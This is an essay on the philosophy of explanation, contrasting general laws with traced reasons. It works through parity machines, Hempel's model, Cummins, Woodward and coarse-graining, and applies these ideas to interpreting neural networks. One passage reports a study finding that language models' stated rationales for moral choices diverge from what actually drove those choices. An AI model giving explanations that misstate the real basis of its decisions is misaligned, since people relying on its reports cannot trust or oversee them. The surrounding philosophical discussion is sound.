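# Governing laws and traced reasons: two ways to explain a physical system or a neural network

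## What is the difference between stating a system's law and tracing one run?

People commonly explain what a physical system does in one of two ways. They can state a general rule that the system obeys, as an astronomer does when explaining a planet's path by the law of gravitation. Or they can trace a single episode from start to finish and identify the intermediate events that produced the outcome, as an accident investigator does. In principle, people can use either approach to explain a computer program, a brain or an artificial neural network (the kind of system behind today's language models).

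The choice matters in practice for neural networks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic who said that they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. In one sense, they have the system's full law. It is easier to judge whether that should count as an explanation, and what tracing one run would add, on a system small enough to work out by hand.

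### One answer by two routes

Computing the parity of a string of bits means deciding whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Parity is written as 1 for odd and 0 for even. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 contains three 1s, so its parity is 1.

One machine takes in the bits one at a time. It stores a single bit, its state, which starts at 0, and it has one rule:

new state = old state XOR next bit

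XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, so an incoming 1 flips the state and an incoming 0 leaves it alone. Starting from 0, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 takes the state through 1, 1, 0, 1. After each bit, the state is the parity of the bits so far, so the final 1 means the string's parity is odd.

A different machine uses a scale. It drops a one-gram weight on the pan for every 1 in the string, all at once, reads the total, 3, and finds 3 in a list of odd numbers. It also answers "odd", and it would give the same answer as the XOR machine on any other string. But it never holds the parity of the first two bits, or of the first three.

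Someone who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell these machines apart. Cognitive scientists call such systems weakly equivalent, a term that Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, takes from Zenon Pylyshyn. Strongly equivalent systems also share the same procedure and the basic operations that make it up. Dawson's example of weak equivalence without strong equivalence is ELIZA, a 1960s program that kept up convincing conversations by fitting people's sentences into templates. Pylyshyn (1998), in *What is Cognitive Science?*, makes the same point about arithmetic. Computers add using binary operations that nobody learns at school, so a program can get a pupil's sums right without explaining how the pupil does them.

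A run is one pass of a system from a particular starting state or input to a particular outcome, and a trace is the sequence of intermediate states in that run. The governing dynamics are the rule that determines the system's next state from its present state, for every state it can be in. (For the XOR machine, the present state includes the bit waiting to come in.) Law-specification means explaining a system by stating its governing dynamics, or some other general rule that its behaviour obeys, such as "the output is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd". Reason-tracing means explaining one output by the intermediate states that led to it, each described by what it stands for. For example, "the answer was 'odd' because the first three bits had even parity and the fourth was a 1" explains a run of the XOR machine, but would be false of the scale.

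So a rule about inputs and outputs doesn't determine the steps of a run, but the governing dynamics do. Given the XOR rule, the starting state and the four bits, anyone can work out the whole trace. The reverse doesn't hold, because a complete trace of one run can fit two different laws, much as one input-output rule can fit two different procedures. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the XOR machine is never in state 0 when the next bit is 0, so this run contains no evidence about what the machine would do there. If we replace XOR with NAND, which gives 0 only when both bits are 1, the trace is still 1, 1, 0, 1. The two rules produce different traces on any string that begins with 0.

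### Scope and vocabulary

The contrast between governing laws and traced reasons combines two distinctions that have no necessary connection.

One difference is scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) opens with the claims "The drought caused the famine" and "Drowsy driving causes crashes". The first is about particular events, which philosophers call tokens, and the second is about types of event. Similarly, a token-level explanation accounts for one event or output in one run, while a type-level explanation accounts for a general pattern or capacity across many runs. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related, and some hold that general causal claims are only generalisations about particular cases. They also disagree about whether deriving an event from a law explains it.

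The other distinction is one of vocabulary. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that the same step in a computer can be described as a magnetised hardware register, a binary string, or the representation of a goal. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that has the causal effects, from its content, which is what that state is about. An explanation can refer only to vehicles and their measured values, or it can refer to contents.

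Suppose an engineer builds the XOR machine as an electronic circuit in which a wire near 5 volts counts as a 1 and a wire near 0 volts counts as a 0. The engineer can explain the circuit's behaviour in four ways.

| | In numbers | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs | An equation of motion: C dV/dt = I(V, input), so that the current I flowing into a wire of capacitance C sets how fast its voltage V changes | An algorithm: new parity = old parity XOR next bit |
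| One run | A numerical trajectory: V is 4.9, then 4.8, then 0.1, then 4.9 volts | A trace of labelled steps: odd, odd, even, odd |

The equation and the algorithm are both law-specification. The list of voltages is a trace, but it is not reason-tracing, because it omits what the voltages stand for. Only the labelled steps are reason-tracing.

People who contrast "laws" with "reasons" are usually comparing the equation with the labelled steps, which differ in two ways. The labelled steps describe one particular run, and they are about odd and even instead of volts. If they seem to explain more than the equation does, either difference may be the cause. Finding out which requires a comparison that holds one of the two fixed, such as the equation with the algorithm or the voltages with the labelled steps.

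The step from numbers to symbols also needs some justification. In the circuit, 4.9 volts and 4.8 volts both count as 1, and this is more than an engineer's way of talking because the rest of the circuit responds to them in the same way. A symbolic state here means a discrete state that stands for something and whose effect on later steps depends on which discrete state it is.

Zednik holds that physical, mathematical and rational explanations are all legitimate and differ only in how useful they are to a given person. Pylyshyn ties the choice more closely to what someone is asking. Explaining why a calculator's printing is faint requires an electrical or mechanical account. Explaining why it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, when additions all take the same time, requires the method of calculation. Proving that the calculator really computes logarithms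 requires describing its states as representing numbers. This seems right, but it does not settle what to do when a system's numbers are plain to see and nobody knows whether it has symbols.

### What happens inside a neural network

Trained neural networks are in roughly that position. An artificial neuron, as Havlík describes it, takes in some numbers, forms a weighted sum and passes the result through a threshold function:

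output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs. Engineers loosely call the w's and the constant b the weights, or parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. These outputs, called activations, are numbers that the network recomputes for each input.

A small network can do the parity task. It has four inputs, one for each bit, and four neurons in the middle layer. Each middle neuron adds up the four bits, with every weight equal to 1. The first outputs 1 if the total is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on up to 4. A final neuron combines the four results with weights +1, −1, +1 and −1, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the total is 3, the middle activations are 1, 1, 1, 0, and the final sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means odd. If the last bit is 0 instead, the middle activations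 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the final sum is 0, which means even. The weights are the same in both runs, and only the activations differ. This network resembles the kitchen scale, and none of its neurons holds a running parity.

A person picked the weights in this example, but in practice training finds them. The weights start as random numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. In ordinary software, a programmer writes source code that a machine then compiles. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* observes that training goes straight from an objective to the finished parameters, without anything like source code in between. So there is no programmer who can tell us which procedure the network follows.

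Most language models are transformers, a design that works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (These tokens are unrelated to token-level explanation.) For each token, the network keeps a long list of activations and updates it layer by layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the interaction of attention heads, feed-forward layers and residual streams. An attention head scores the tokens at other positions and brings in information from them in proportion to the scores. A feed-forward layer transforms the activations at each position separately. The residual stream is the running total to which the attention heads and feed-forward layers add their results. Engineers often call the attention scores "attention weights", a misleading name because the network computes them anew for every text, which makes them activations.

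After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A run of a language model thus extends both through the layers and along the growing text, and researchers identify an internal state by its layer and token position.

A network's weights resemble a law, and its activations resemble a run. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares the parameters to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that executes it, and the activations to the contents of memory while it runs. The weights are a finite description of what the network would do on an astronomically large set of inputs, while the activations come from processing one of those inputs. The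 weights determine what the network does only in combination with the architecture, so the law includes both. Although a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, as Havlík notes, developers deliberately add randomness to the choice of the next token. The law of the whole system then gives probabilities for the next token, and which token was actually picked is a fact about the run.

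Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model as one composite function would be useless on its own for explaining its behaviour in specific contexts. They are probably right, but the description's generality cannot be the only problem. A record of every activation from one run would be a complete trace of that specific case, but it would be billions of numbers long, and hardly anyone would feel better informed about why the model answered as it did. An explanation also needs a vocabulary for describing the computation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list the candidates in current use: single neurons, features (patterns of activation that researchers treat as units), circuits of interacting parts, and trajectories through a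 space of states. They warn that information an analyst can recover from the activations may play no part in producing the output.

A network trained on a step-by-step task does not necessarily go through the steps. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to work out the final order of some objects after a series of reshufflings. Each reshuffling has a parity, odd or even, set by the number of swaps it takes, and the parity of the whole series is the sum of these parities modulo 2, as with the bits. Each model learned one of two procedures, largely by chance, and the researchers found no evidence that either one simulates the reshufflings in order.

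### Causes and justifications

"Reason" is also ambiguous, because it can mean what justifies an act, what motivates the person who does it, or what explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe that she is unfaithful. She is innocent, so no reason justifies the killing. Othello sees her infidelity as his reason, but it never happened, and it is his belief in it that explains the killing. Even when there is a good reason for an act, it may not be why someone does it. For example, a government might tax sugary drinks because some of its members own shares in a low-sugar rival, even though the tax would also reduce child obesity.

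The parity machines show the same difference between justification and cause, with no psychology involved. "There are three 1s, and three is an odd number" justifies the answer "odd" whichever machine gave it. It also describes the cause in the scale, which did arrive at 3, but not in the XOR machine, where the number 3 never occurred. If a broken machine's output wire were stuck at 1, the sentence would justify the answer just as well, but the cause would be the fault in the wire.

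Tracing a system's reasons means looking for the cause of its decision. People who ask an AI system for its reasons may want that cause or may want a justification, and the two are easily confused. According to a survey of AI research quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a justification explains why a decision is good, and may or may not do so by explaining how the system made it. The difference can be observed in language models. *Follow the Norm* (2026) tested three models on 100 moral dilemmas and found that, in all three, the action the model selected diverged systematically from the rationale it stated. Such a rationale may still be a sound argument for some action, but it is poor evidence of what produced the choice.

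## Does deriving an event from laws explain it?

A sound argument for an answer can fail to describe what produced the answer. The most influential twentieth-century theory of scientific explanation nevertheless treats explanations as a kind of argument. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that scientists explain an event by deducing a description of it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". It has the following form:

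C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (the particular conditions)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (the general laws)
therefore E (the event)

In their opening example, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The conditions are that a glass tube partly full of mercury has gone into hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside it, so the level drops. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass did, and the level rises.

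For Hempel and Oppenheim, an explanation must deduce the event from premises that are testable and true, and the deduction must need at least one law. An explanation then has the same form as a prediction, and the only difference is whether someone gives the premises before or after the event. The model also covers regularities, such as Galileo's law of falling bodies, which follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth.

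According to *The First Decade (1948-57)*, a history of the subject, the paper drew only one major critical article in its first ten years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, part of the model's appeal is the idea that we understand why something happened once we see that, given the laws and the circumstances, we should have expected it. Hempel also had an answer for explanations that mention no law. Michael Scriven had argued that saying a knee hitting a desk caused an inkwell to tip over is already a complete explanation. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" here is tacitly claiming that some law links such impacts to such spills.

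The XOR machine fits the model if its rule counts as a law. The rule, the starting state 0 and the string 1, 0, 1, 1 together entail the final state 1. A shorter deduction starts from the fact that the output is 1 exactly when the string has an odd number of 1s. This string has three, so the output is 1. The shorter deduction leaves out every intermediate state, and it also works for a machine that weighs all the 1s at once. Both deductions meet the four requirements, as would a deduction from any general rule that correctly described a trained network's outputs.

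### Derivations that run the wrong way

The best-known objection involves a flagpole. Suppose the pole is 10 metres high and the sun stands 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ = 10 / 0.577 ≈ 17.3 metres

This deduction seems to explain the shadow's length. But with the same law and angle, we can also deduce the pole's height from the 17.3-metre shadow, since 17.3 × 0.577 ≈ 10. The second deduction is just as valid and its premises are just as true, yet hardly anyone would accept that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

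A deduction can also include something irrelevant. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, all males who regularly take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a male who regularly takes them, so John Jones fails to get pregnant. The generalisation is true and the deduction needs it, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome.

The flagpole problem can also arise from a system's governing dynamics alone. XOR works backwards as well as forwards, because the old state equals the new state XOR the bit. Anyone who knows that the XOR machine ended in state 1 after reading 1, 0, 1, 1 can work back through states 0, 1 and 1 to the starting state, 0. But the final state did not make the machine start at 0. Newton's laws likewise allow astronomers to calculate the planets' present positions from their future ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions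 a possible response, which is to accept that neither direction explains more than the other in fundamental physics. That may be tenable for planets, but it would be odd to say this of a machine that somebody set to 0 before feeding it any bits.

The usual diagnosis is that an explanation has to cite causes. The pole's height causes the shadow's length, not the reverse. Philosophers disagree about how much of the model to keep. Some keep deduction from laws and look for something to add to it. Others think explanations shouldn't aim to show that an event was to be expected.

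### Cummins's case against laws

The philosopher Robert Cummins belongs to the second group. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), he argued that no law explains an event merely by covering it. In his view, laws "simply tell us what happens".

His model case is a formula that Johann Balmer found in the nineteenth century for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off:

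λ = 364.56 nm × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, the fraction is 9/5 and the wavelength is about 656 nanometres, which is red light. For n = 4, the fraction is 16/12 and the wavelength is about 486 nanometres, which is blue-green. Hydrogen does emit light at these wavelengths, so the formula and the value of n entail a true description of each line. But nobody thinks the formula explains why the lines are there. The explanation came from later models of the atom, in which an electron emits light as it drops from one energy level to another. Defenders of the deductive-nomological model concede this and have looked for a test that would separate Balmer's formula from explanatory laws. Cummins suspects that they have failed because no such test exists.

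He points out that psychologists usually call their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaker's mouth tend to hear the consonant the mouth appears to be making. If someone asks why they heard it, "because of the McGurk effect" only restates the puzzle in general terms, much as Molière's comic doctors say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". An effect of this kind holds for a particular sort of system because of how that system is built and organised, so the law specifies something that science has to explain.

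Cummins also separates explaining from predicting, which Hempel and Oppenheim had linked. People predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions. The opposite can happen with a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose rule table determines its next step from its internal state and the symbol it is reading. Someone with the table can explain everything the machine is able to do, but may be unable to predict what it will do without knowing its starting state. The XOR machine is a small example. If its starting state is unknown, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 might produce 1 (from a start at 0) or 0 (from a start at 1).

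The tide tables seem to me the stronger half of this argument. Hempel and Oppenheim could reply that the owner of the Turing machine understands what it can do but has not yet explained any particular output. Once the owner knows the starting state, they can both deduce the output and explain it.

Cummins thinks psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. He imagines two multiplying machines. M1 uses the method taught at school. To multiply 7 by 24, it works out 4 × 7 = 28 and 20 × 7 = 140 and adds them. M2 adds up 24 sevens. Both get 168, and they agree on every other product. But M2 takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, whereas M1 takes about the same time for both, because both numbers have two digits. The timing is a side effect of M2's method. It is evidence about which method the machine uses, though nobody would build a theory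 just to explain it.

The evidence from timing is not conclusive. Cummins adds a third machine, M3, which calculates how long a machine that multiplies by repeated addition would take and delays its answers to match. M3 would be hard to detect from the outside. An investigator might manage to disable the timing without disabling the multiplication, or might try numbers so large that calculating the delay takes longer than the delay should last.

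On this view, we explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and saying how they are organised, as one might explain a factory's ability to make cars by listing the jobs on the assembly line and their order. Cummins calls this functional analysis. He requires that the analysis eventually reach capacities that the system's actual structure can account for, because otherwise there is no reason to think the system works that way.

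This alternative is a type-level explanation, since the school method explains how M1 multiplies any pair of numbers. It also still uses general rules. A Turing machine's table is a general rule about what follows what, and Cummins thinks the table allows us to explain the machine. So his argument counts against rules that link inputs to outputs, such as "M2 takes time proportional to the multiplier". It is much weaker against a statement of a system's governing dynamics that shows how the system is organised.

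Cummins makes an exception for fundamental physics. Everything obeys the basic laws of motion, however it is constructed. At that level, he writes, "all you can do is say how things are", so explanation stops at stating the law. A brain or a computer behaves as it does because of its special construction, so we can always ask how that construction produces the behavior.

Even a law that needs explaining can help to explain a single event. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver describe Anna, whose balloon pops after she heats it with a hairdryer. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature. At constant pressure, warming the gas from 20°C to 80°C (293 to 353 kelvin) makes it expand by about a fifth. The law and the hairdryer largely explain why the balloon popped. The law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated,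 because that is the law's own content, and explaining it requires mentioning molecules. Siegel and Craver contrast the gas law with the regular sequence of high and low tides. Low tide doesn't cause high tide, so the regularity explains neither. Cummins's claim therefore seems too strong for single events, because some laws connect causes with their consequences, and citing those laws does explain such events.

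### What one event needs

If explanations cite causes, we need an account of what causes are. In the 1980s, Salmon based his on physical processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a genuine causal process can carry a mark, as a scuffed baseball carries its scuff along with it. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a dent made in its outline at one place, say by a second object blocking the light, disappears as the shadow moves on. Two processes interact when they meet and both come away changed, as when cars collide. On this view, explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led up to it.

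This is literally a trace, but it includes irrelevant factors. When a cue strikes a billiard ball, it passes on both momentum and a smear of chalk. The ball carries both across the table, but only the momentum explains where the next ball goes. Christopher Hitchcock, who raised this objection, pointed out that the same problem arises in the case of John Jones. The pills dissolve and enter his bloodstream through an unbroken series of causal processes, but they are still irrelevant to the outcome. Salmon later conceded that tracing processes isn't enough without information about which factors are relevant.

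A complete trace can also be impractical. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and nobody can follow them all. Peter Railton's notion of an ideal explanatory text offers one way to handle this. The ideal text for an event would describe every link in the network of causes behind it, the laws that govern each link, and the derivations of those laws. No one ever writes such a text. On Railton's view, people explain an event whenever they supply some of the information the text would contain, so "a rock hit it" can explain a broken bottle. This view allows short explanations and includes both laws and traces in the ideal text, but it doesn't specify which parts of the text answer a particular question.

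James Woodward's theory is more helpful here. He defines an intervention as an experimental change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents his view that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An explanation of why E had a certain value needs a generalisation E = f(C), the actual value of C, and a derivation of E from the two. It must also show how E would have differed if C had been different.

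This test solves the flagpole puzzle. Cutting two metres off the pole shortens the shadow from 17.3 to about 13.9 metres, but shortening the shadow with a floodlight leaves the pole unchanged, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. John Jones's pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either. Woodward keeps the derivation that Hempel and Oppenheim wanted, but his generalisations needn't be laws. Hooke's law, which says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it has been stretched, fails when the spring is stretched too far, but it still explains the spring's behaviour within its range.

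For the pole and its shadow, Woodward's test needs only the height of one and the length of the other, with no intermediate states. Intermediate states are needed when an outcome could have come about in more than one way. Suppose Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Billy's rock shatters it just before Suzy's arrives. "A well-aimed rock shatters a bottle" and "Suzy threw a well-aimed rock" entail that the bottle shattered, but Suzy's throw did not break it. Asking what would have happened without Billy's throw doesn't identify the cause either, because the bottle would have broken anyway. Billy's throw is the cause because of what happened between the throws and the outcome. His rock reached the bottle while it was still whole, and Suzy's arrived after it had shattered.

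A law detailed enough to cover the positions and speeds of both rocks would get this right, because anyone who used it to calculate the intermediate states would find Billy's rock arriving first. People often name a cause without mentioning intermediate states, as Scriven did with his knee and the inkwell, and this is usually harmless. But which cause is the right one can depend on those states, and a general rule connecting starting conditions with outcomes may leave them out.

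### Pegs, dominoes and levels of description

A separate question is how detailed the description of those states should be. Hilary Putnam's example is a board with two holes, a square one inch across and a circle one inch in diameter. A rigid cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches. In principle, someone could deduce the same result from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board and the forces between them. Putnam thought this deduction would be a poor explanation, if it was one at all, because it would obscure the relevant sizes, shapes and rigidity. Those facts apply just as well to a peg made of another rigid material.

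Douglas Hofstadter gives a more elaborate example in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). He imagines a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that stand up again a moment after they fall. It tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, a person sets up 641 dominoes in the input section and tips the first one. Loops of dominoes check for divisibility by 2, 3 and so on, and a particular row falls if any loop detects a divisor. An onlooker points to a domino in that row and asks why it never falls. One answer is that the domino before it never falls, and another is that 641 is prime.

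The reviewer in Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* saw "no escape from" Hofstadter's argument and called it arbitrary to treat microphysical explanations as more fundamental. The reviewer also complained that Hofstadter later abandons the argument when he says that consciousness cannot push matter around because physical law is enough to determine what matter does. The reviewer objected that physical laws don't push anything either.

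Woodward's test helps show why the second answer is better. If the input had been 640, a loop would have found the divisor 2 and the domino would have fallen. If it had been 643, another prime, the domino would have stayed up. An onlooker who learns that the domino stayed up because 641 is prime knows what to expect in all these cases, while one who learns only that its neighbour didn't fall still has to ask why the neighbour didn't fall.

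But the two answers differ in scope as well as vocabulary. The answer about the neighbour concerns one link in a single run, while the answer about primes relies on a general rule that the domino falls exactly when the input has a divisor. This rule would hold for any correct prime-tester with such a domino, whatever its method, and would be false of a network in which glue held the domino upright. So the example makes a good case for a high-level general rule, but not for a trace in the language of arithmetic, which would go through the tests in order: dividing by 2 leaves a remainder, dividing by 3 leaves a remainder, and so on.

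Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a way for high-level facts to explain an event without producing it. In one of their examples, a sealed glass cracks because the water inside it is boiling. A particular molecule cracks the glass by striking it hard enough, but the boiling ensures that some molecule will do this, even if that one misses. They call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures a result that the hardware produces. A high-level property programs for an effect when every detailed arrangement that could underlie the property would produce that effect.

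Bliss and Fernandez argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that program explanation covers only some of the explanations outside physics, because it works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. A higher-level property, as the term is usually used, belongs to a whole rather than to its parts. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that fills a certain role. The distinction matters for psychology because many philosophers think that mental states are higher-order properties.

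Reductionists, who give priority to the lowest level, have a serious reply in Elliott Sober's arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Sober holds that extra detail never spoils an explanation and at worst makes it explain "too much". He adds that the low-level details produce whatever happens at higher levels. He also argues that only physics can give a complete causal account of any single event, and that the feeling that a high-level account is more illuminating is partly subjective.

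Sober is right that primality adds no force to the dominoes. But a complete account of what happened can lack information about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone recorded the path of every molecule in a gas as it expanded to a certain final pressure. The record would leave out that a vast number of other paths lead to the same pressure, which is part of why the gas ended up there. Similarly, each carcinogen in smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking makes a difference to most of them.

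Michael Strevens draws on both sides. He starts with all the physical influences on an event and removes every detail that the event did not depend on. To explain why a window broke at all, he would leave out facts that affected only the pattern of the cracks. The resulting explanation may be quite abstract, but it still describes what physically happened in that case.

### Intermediate states without symbols

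These disputes about detail are separate from the question of whether the intermediate states stand for something. Biologists, for example, can follow each step in a nerve cell's response to a signal without asking what any of the steps mean. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, asks what explains a nerve cell's capacity to release signalling chemicals at one end when such chemicals reach the other. In the textbook answer, the chemicals bind to receptors, channels open, sodium rushes in and changes the voltage across the membrane, and the change spreads along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release.

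An account that traces the steps from input to output can still get them wrong. Franklin-Hall describes three that do. One traces the steps through a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the binding but does not affect the release. Another divides the cell into four equal chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The third follows every atom. Philosophers who favour explanation by mechanisms reject all three because they think an account should cite real causes, natural parts and the right level of detail. Franklin-Hall argues that they have not yet spelled out these standards well enough to rule these accounts out.

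Her complaint seems fair, and it applies to any list of a neural network's intermediate states. But a standard can rule out the quarter-cells without requiring symbols. Salmon wanted states that carry physical influence, and Woodward wanted factors that would change the outcome if changed. A voltage can satisfy both, which is one reason some cognitive scientists hope to explain thinking with equations of motion.

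An electronic version of the XOR machine also satisfies both. After the string 1, 0, 1, 1, its state wire ends near 5 volts because it was near 0 volts when the final 1 arrived. An engineer can check this by forcing the wire to 5 volts just before that bit arrives, which makes it end near 0 volts instead. This explains one output causally, through an intermediate state, without using the word "even".

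## When does a physical process have symbolic states of its own?

An engineer designed the XOR circuit so that any voltage near 5 would act as a 1. Nobody designed a gas or a brain that way, but anyone can measure some quantity in one, pick a cut-off, and write 1 when the value is above it and 0 when it is below. This always produces a string of symbols. It is harder to tell whether the symbols belong to the process or are only the observer's shorthand.

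### A complete record without a law

The study of such strings is called symbolic dynamics, and a standard example is the doubling map. The state is a number x, at least 0 and less than 1. Each step doubles x and drops any whole number from the result:

x → 2x mod 1

Starting from 0.3, the run goes 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. (Doubling 0.6 gives 1.2, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.2.) If we write 0 when x is below one half and 1 otherwise, we get 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which are the first five binary digits of 0.3. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does for a decimal, so each step brings the next digit to the front.

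The record is complete in the sense that, if it continued forever, it would determine the starting point exactly. The first symbol narrows the starting point to half of the range, the second to a quarter, and all five together to between 0.28125 and 0.3125. A way of dividing up the states so that an endless record determines the starting point is called a generating partition. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) gives the example of a firefly circling in a box. If an observer notes which part of the box the firefly is in at intervals √2 times as long as one circuit, an endless record loses no information about its position. If the observer looked every half circuit instead, the record would alternate between the same two places and never narrow the position further.

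*Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics* treats the generating property as an important constraint on any workable symbolic description of a system. But that property doesn't give the symbols a law of their own. In the run from 0.3, the first 0 is followed by a 1 and the second by another 0. The underlying numbers explain the difference, since 0.3 doubles to 0.6 and 0.2 only to 0.4, but the current symbol alone doesn't determine the next one. Including earlier symbols doesn't help, because two starting points can share their first million digits and differ in the next one. The endless string does obey a rule, "delete the first digit", but that string is x in another notation.

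The run from 0.3 is also regular. Its symbols are a 0 followed by 1, 0, 0, 1 over and over. A run from one third gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, so the first pattern is not a law, though someone who saw only the run from 0.3 might take it for one.

### Grouping and stepping

Suppose a counter has six states, counting from 0 to 5 and then returning to 0. If we sort its states into even and odd, the groups have a simple law, because the counter switches groups at every step. If we instead sort them into low (0, 1, 2) and high (3, 4, 5), knowing that the count is low doesn't settle which group comes next, because the counter stays low from 0 or 1 but goes high from 2.

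To put this generally, let F be the rule that takes each state x to the next, and let g be the grouping. The grouping is a closed coarse-graining if there is some rule G for the groups such that, for every state x,

g(F(x)) = G(g(x))

In words, stepping and then grouping gives the same result as grouping and then stepping. From a count of 2, we can step to 3 and group it as odd, or group 2 as even and apply the rule "switch", which also gives odd. No such rule exists for low and high, because G(low) would have to be low when the count is 1 and high when it is 2.

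Of the 203 ways to sort this counter's six states into groups, only four are closed. One separates odd counts from even counts, and another sorts the counts by their remainder on division by 3. The other two give every state its own group or put all six in one. With a single group, the only law is "stay in this group", which is true but useless, so closure alone doesn't make a grouping worth having.

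In the XOR circuit, the grouping of voltages into 0s and 1s is closed once we include the incoming bit, so the state wire's next group depends only on that bit and its current group.

### Simple laws in complicated systems

Closed coarse-grainings also exist in systems that look very complicated. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for them in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. They concentrated on the 256 simplest kinds, in which the cells form a row, each cell is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

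Stephen Wolfram had suggested that many of these automata are computationally irreducible. The governing dynamics of such a system determine every run, but no method can find the state after a million steps much faster than running the automaton for a million steps.

In the automaton called rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111 (with 1 for black), and white otherwise. The patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and called a block black only if all three cells were black. They found that these blocks follow a much simpler rule, in which a block is black three steps later only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

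This is easy to check by hand. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier, and from nine black cells in a row three steps earlier. Those nine cells make up three whole blocks. Conversely, nine black cells in a row always leave the middle three black after three steps.

The details that this grouping discards still affect the individual cells. Swapping one pattern in a white block for another white pattern can cause changes that spread through the cells without limit, but it never alters the colour of any block.

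Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 automata, and suspected they had missed the other 16 only because they lacked computing power. One of the 240 was rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the space ahead is empty. Grouping the road into pairs of cells, each holding zero, one or two cars, gives a closed description in terms of empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

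Some irreducible systems therefore have predictable aspects, but these can be uninteresting. The same two physicists discuss rule 110 in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be irreducible. Under this rule, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting state. If we sort blocks of five cells into "01010" and "anything else", we therefore get a simple law: every block is "anything else" from the first step on. This coarse-graining is closed, but it reveals almost nothing about what rule 110 computes.

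### Patterns with exceptions

Few groupings of states in nature are perfectly closed. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) defended a looser standard that allows for errors. He printed six frames of 900 dots, all made by a program that drew five black bars and added random noise. The noise ranged from very little to so much that nobody could see the bars. Listing the colour of every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett holds that a pattern really exists in some data if a description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

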